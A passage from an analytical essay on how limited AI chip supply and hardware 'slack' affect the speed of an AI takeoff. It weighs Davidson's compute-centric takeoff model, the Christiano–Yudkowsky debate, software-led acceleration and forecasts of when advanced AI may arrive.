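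The estimated number of chips, by contrast, now looks too low. If world sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and installation takes three months, about 42 million H100 equivalents will be in operation at the end of the year. The five American hyperscalers would own about 30 million of them if their share stays at 71%. Under the usual assumptions of a 100-day run, 35% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, those 30 million could perform about 9e28 FLOP. That is 180 times Grok 4's training compute, but only about 18 times the record for December 2026 if the record had kept growing fivefold a year.

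Such a run would require the government to take OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the world's AI services offline for over three months. Some of the chips are outside the United States. Epoch adds that such a project might start only in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of new chips. Starting with the full run would also be too risky, so engineers would first need a series of smaller runs to find out what breaks. OpenAI needed more time and people than it expected even for GPT-4.5, a far more modest step.

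## What a supply-bound frontier implies for the speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Slack affects how suddenly that could happen. If slack is 100, one company can raise the record a hundredfold in the time a single run takes. If slack is near 1, the company would first have to order chips that nobody has made yet, so a sudden jump from scale alone is much less likely.

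Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives several reasons why the speed of takeoff matters. A fast takeoff leaves less time to respond to early evidence of danger and to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet do serious harm. It also makes it more likely that one company or country gets far ahead, because the others have less time to catch up.

### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

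In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with the alternatives. According to Davidson, no doubling of world output since the year 1100 has been more than three times as fast as the one before it.

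Christiano's reasoning is mostly economic. Before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will be able to build a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal, and he expects people to see this coming and invest heavily. If a company could raise some sum to train a system capable of taking over the world, he argues, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier for a system that merely transformed the world. The owner would have had six months of enormous profits.

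Applied to computing, this implies that investors will use up an overhang as soon as larger models are profitable, before it becomes dangerous. This depends on investors noticing the opportunity, which they largely failed to do in 2020. By November 2026 they were ordering nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as the company had for sale, so this part of his argument looks stronger than when he wrote it.

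Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a far more abrupt takeoff, answered the essay point by point in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but doubts that it will impress anybody. The decisive system might be the first to prompt "a boardroom decision to go all in and invest $100M on scaling the AI". He also imagines a developer giving a promising system ten or a hundred times more compute.

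This objection is now much weaker at the frontier. Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, so $100 million is no longer enough for a record-size run, and no single company has the chips for a run a hundred times larger. But overhang is measured from the largest run, and developers usually try new methods in small ones first. Even with no overhang, a developer that found a much better method in an experiment of 1e24 FLOP could scale it up 500 times, to the size of Grok 4.

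Yudkowsky's other objections don't depend on the supply of chips. He thinks ability may have thresholds, as a nuclear reaction does. The reaction dies out when each neutron produces slightly less than one more on average, and grows when each produces slightly more than one. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. If AI has such a threshold, a supply-bound developer could cross it through ordinary growth.

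### How Davidson's model uses up spare capacity

Davidson measures progress in effective compute, the number of operations a training run would have needed with the algorithms of 2020. It grows when developers spend more on a run, when a dollar buys more operations, or when algorithms improve. The length of takeoff is then the size of a gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it:

years = gap ÷ (growth in spending + growth in operations per dollar + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

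Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do practically all the cognitive tasks people are paid for. Davidson's best guess is that it needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20% of those tasks, though he wouldn't be surprised by 10 times or 100 million times. Differences in brain size and IQ among people suggest a gap of 100 to 1,000 times. Large differences in how much training AI needs for different tasks suggest a gap nearer 100,000 times.

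His model treats spare capacity as the share of the world's computing that the largest training run does not yet use. He expects governments and technology companies to "wake up" at some point to the fact that advanced AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy. Spending on the largest run then grows at 97% a year, with 75 percentage points coming from taking a larger share of existing chips and 22 from making more. These rates compound continuously, so 97% means spending multiplies by about 2.6 each year. Once the share reaches its limit, growth slows to 22%, or about 1.25-fold a year.

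Davidson calls these numbers wild guesses. In one passage he puts the share's growth at 110%, or about tenfold every two years instead of every three. He thinks a hundredfold rise in a single year is conceivable.

He sets the limit at about 10% of the computation the world could do in a year, for instance 30% of all chips for four months. The largest run in 2022 was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. He expected the largest run's budget to grow 400-fold by 2030 and the world's computing only fivefold, which would leave room for a further 10- to 100-fold increase.

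The room for larger training runs on existing chips had already shrunk that far by the end of 2025. Thirty per cent of the 16 million H100 equivalents then in operation could have performed about 1.7e28 FLOP in four months at 35% utilisation. That is 35 times Grok 4's training compute, or 16 times what the record would have been if it had kept growing fivefold a year. Even Google, the largest owner, had only about a quarter of the world's chips.

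The table uses a simplified version of the model to show how long it takes to cross Davidson's gap of 10,000 when the largest run can also take a larger share of the world's chips. It assumes that chip numbers grow at 22%, operations per dollar at their recent 25% and algorithms at 31%, for a total of 78%.

| Room to raise the share | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 11.8 |
| Tenfold | 8.9 |
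| Hundredfold | 6.0 |

Using the spare capacity in one jump rather than over several years would hardly change the final date, because developers gain the same factor either way, but it would give people much less warning. If the gap is only a hundredfold and the spare capacity is just as large, a single training run could close the gap. Davidson describes one large actor making a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and using it for a run a hundred times larger than any before.

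Such a deal would have been far easier to pay for in 2020, when Nvidia's data centre sales were less than $10 billion a year. Buying the chips sold in 2025 would cost nearly $200 billion, and much of the future memory supply is already under contract. A government could override those contracts, but a company would have to outbid everyone who had signed one.

Davidson's model also implies that training larger models early makes takeoff safer in one respect, because it uses up the spare capacity while AI is still weak, so nobody can put it all to use at once later. He doesn't recommend this, because larger models might also alert governments and investors sooner, bringing advanced AI forward by years and leaving less time to prepare. Developers have since scaled up anyway, mostly for commercial reasons.

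The full model also includes AI doing some of the work. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation of the model, describes two of the feedback loops. Better AI automates more tasks, which attracts more investment and so produces better AI. Better AI also speeds up hardware research, which makes computing cheaper. With such loops, the model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them, and less than another year to significantly superhuman systems, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Automation is presumably a large part of why three years is shorter than the six to twelve in the table.

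### What a tenfold step saves

To isolate the effect of slack from the rest of the model, suppose advanced AI needs a training run a thousand times larger than today's. The table shows how long it takes to reach that size at three steady growth rates, and how much time a developer saves by first pooling existing chips for a single tenfold jump.

| Growth in training compute | Years to a thousandfold | Years after a tenfold jump | Years saved |
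|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 2-fold a year | 10.0 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

The middle row roughly matches recent growth in newly sold chips. A jump saves more time when supply grows slowly, because it replaces more years of waiting. A developer or government therefore gains more from taking over other people's chips as supply tightens. But a developer can make the jump only once, and afterwards its models grow no faster than before. If the usable slack is 5 instead of 10, the saving falls to 1.2 to 2.3 years.

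Supply could eventually grow more slowly than any of these rates. Davidson based his estimate of 22% annual growth in chip numbers on loose comparisons, including wartime munitions production, which mostly grew 20% to 45% a year, and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. Combined with 25% a year from cheaper computing, his estimate implies that the world's computing output grows about 1.6-fold a year. AI computing supply has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but Davidson was counting chips of all kinds, and AI has grown partly by using factories that had made chips for phones and PCs. If growth fell to 1.6-fold a year once that shift ended, a thousandfold increase would take almost 15 years.

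### Better algorithms need no new factories

The main objection to this argument is that takeoff could be fast even without more hardware. If AI systems can do AI research, a developer can run them on the chips it already has. Better algorithms would then let those chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would find still better algorithms.

Whether it speeds up or fizzles out depends on how quickly research gets harder. Davidson estimates that every doubling of all the research effort so far makes algorithms efficient enough for 1.25 further doublings. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes

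2^(1/1.25) ≈ 1.74

times as much work as the one before. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers a fleet can run. The next doubling then takes 1.74 ÷ 2 = 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first one took a year, the rest would come faster and faster, and an unlimited number would fit into less than eight years. In practice algorithms would reach some limit first.

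With a return of 0.8 instead of 1.25, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion. The dividing line is a return of 1. Davidson's figure isn't far above that, and he says the data for software are much less certain than those for hardware. His data on research effort were counts of people publishing in three areas of machine learning. His best source on results was a study of how quickly the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, had fallen.

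The calculation also leaves out experiments. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of experiments a fixed fleet can run. Forethought, a research group that Davidson later joined, argued in 2025 that a software-led explosion was still possible, because AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and stop the bad ones earlier, and better algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs. Critics reply that ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them near the size of the largest models, and those tests need more compute as the models grow.

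The dispute is largely about how small an experiment can be and still be informative. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed about 5e27 FLOP in a hundred days, enough for 5,000 experiments of 1e24 FLOP each but only 50 of 1e26. The smaller experiments might keep a very large number of AI researchers busy, but most of those researchers would be waiting for compute if each experiment needed 1e26 FLOP.

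Developers' research budgets partly support the critics, because final training runs take only a small part of them and much of the rest pays for experiments. Epoch AI also expects that slower growth in computing would force developers to run fewer or smaller experiments, making new algorithms harder to find. But these budgets reflect how people do research when good researchers are scarce, so they are weaker evidence of how a million AI researchers would use the same chips.

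In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback loops in AI development "not currently strong enough" for a runaway acceleration, but that judgement covers only present systems, which are improving quickly. Steve Newman of Second Thoughts thinks AI began to speed up its own development in 2026 and may "pick up the slack" as the hardware overhang runs out. He expects AI to help design more efficient chips, generate its own training data and make researchers faster. He also says leading American developers have been cutting the cost of a given level of ability about tenfold a year. That is much faster than chip supply has grown, though making an existing ability cheaper is easier than reaching a new one.

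### Whether AI could speed up construction

AI might also ease the limits on hardware. Better chip designs are the quickest way, because they raise the output of existing factories. Davidson estimates that each doubling of all past hardware research has doubled operations per dollar 5.2 times, a much better return than for software. If total research effort grew 17% a year, computing per dollar would double about every nine months.

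Davidson expects this to take more than ten years if people do the research, because a sudden rise in yearly effort at first adds only a little to the research already done. A large supply of AI researchers could shorten the delay by raising effort all at once. He worries that his model is too cautious even about human researchers, since it leaves out a possible one-off jump in spending. He also assumes that returns fall as chips approach physical limits.

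Factories and power stations are harder to build quickly. Epoch AI suggests that robots might speed up construction and that AI might improve project design, but calls this very speculative. It doesn't expect waiting times to shrink enough to prevent a slowdown. Environmental reviews also cause delays. Federal reviews in the United States averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch expects them to be less of an obstacle under the present government.

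Yudkowsky agrees that rules and bureaucracy hold back the physical economy, but he draws the opposite conclusion about takeoff. He notes that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that approval takes up the rest of the time. He concludes that AI won't visibly transform the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, so nobody should expect years of rapid growth as a warning.

Davidson separates the growth of AI's abilities from the growth of its effects. In his model, even unlimited thinking raises world output only about fourfold until there is more equipment or better technology. Research done entirely on computers could therefore advance quickly while the supply of new factories and power stations grew slowly. How much that slow supply growth would restrain AI itself depends on how much computing the research needs.

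### Forecasts that assume slower growth

In 2025 Epoch AI described longer waits for returns, which would mean that the first developer to reach $1 trillion of computing does so about five years later. Epoch thought training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could give them a larger share of their chips, but that this growth would have to slow at some point afterward. In 2026 it forecast another slowdown once the leading developers run out of other people's chips to take over, but saw no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029 even with that slowdown.

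Neither forecast gives a date for advanced AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 projection allows a comparison because it includes a slowdown. In it, effective compute grows 84% a year until the largest training run costs 1% of American GDP, and 59% a year after that. Davidson calculates that crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one.

The same can be done with more recent rates. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year until the start of 2028 and 2.5-fold a year from then on. Each remaining year of the old trend then takes

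log(5) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 1.76 years

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, close to their recent pace, growth in effective compute slows only from 15-fold to 7.5-fold a year, and progress that would have taken one year on the old trend takes 1.34 years. The table applies both figures to three possible arrival dates for advanced AI that someone might have expected under the old trend.

| Expected on the old trend | Counting hardware only | With algorithms improving threefold a year |
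|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | October 2029 | May 2029 |
| January 2032 | January 2035 | May 2033 |
| January 2038 | mid-2045 | mid-2041 |

The slowdown barely changes a forecast of advanced AI by 2029, but could add several years to a forecast of the late 2030s, which widens the disagreement between forecasters. If large training runs don't produce advanced AI before chip supply becomes the limit, the wait afterwards could be long. The last column may be too optimistic, because algorithms would probably improve more slowly if developers had less computing power for experiments.

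### Sudden change without a larger training run

The scenario most sensitive to slack is the sudden hundredfold jump that Jones feared in 2020. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's slack was a factor of 5 to 10, equivalent to 12 to 17 months of growth at fivefold a year. That is enough to give it a lead over competitors and perhaps to cause an unpleasant surprise, but the other developers had fleets of roughly similar size and could have responded with large runs of their own.

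Slack also builds up when developers pause training but keep buying chips, though more slowly when chips are scarce. A pause that also covered chip purchases would largely prevent this, but algorithms could still improve in the meantime.

But a developer with no slack could still cause a sudden change by running the model it had just trained. This is the older sense of a hardware overhang, and a shortage of training chips doesn't remove it. Davidson uses a common estimate that a human brain does about 1e15 operations a second, but warns that the comparison may not mean much. Matching that takes about three H100s at 35% utilisation. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 could therefore have run the equivalent of about 600,000 human brains, day and night.

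In Davidson's model, the world can usually run 10 billion AGIs less than two years after somebody trains the first one. This is partly because training an AGI takes so much computing that a world able to do it already has enough chips to run a very large number of copies, and partly because those copies then improve both the chips and the algorithms.
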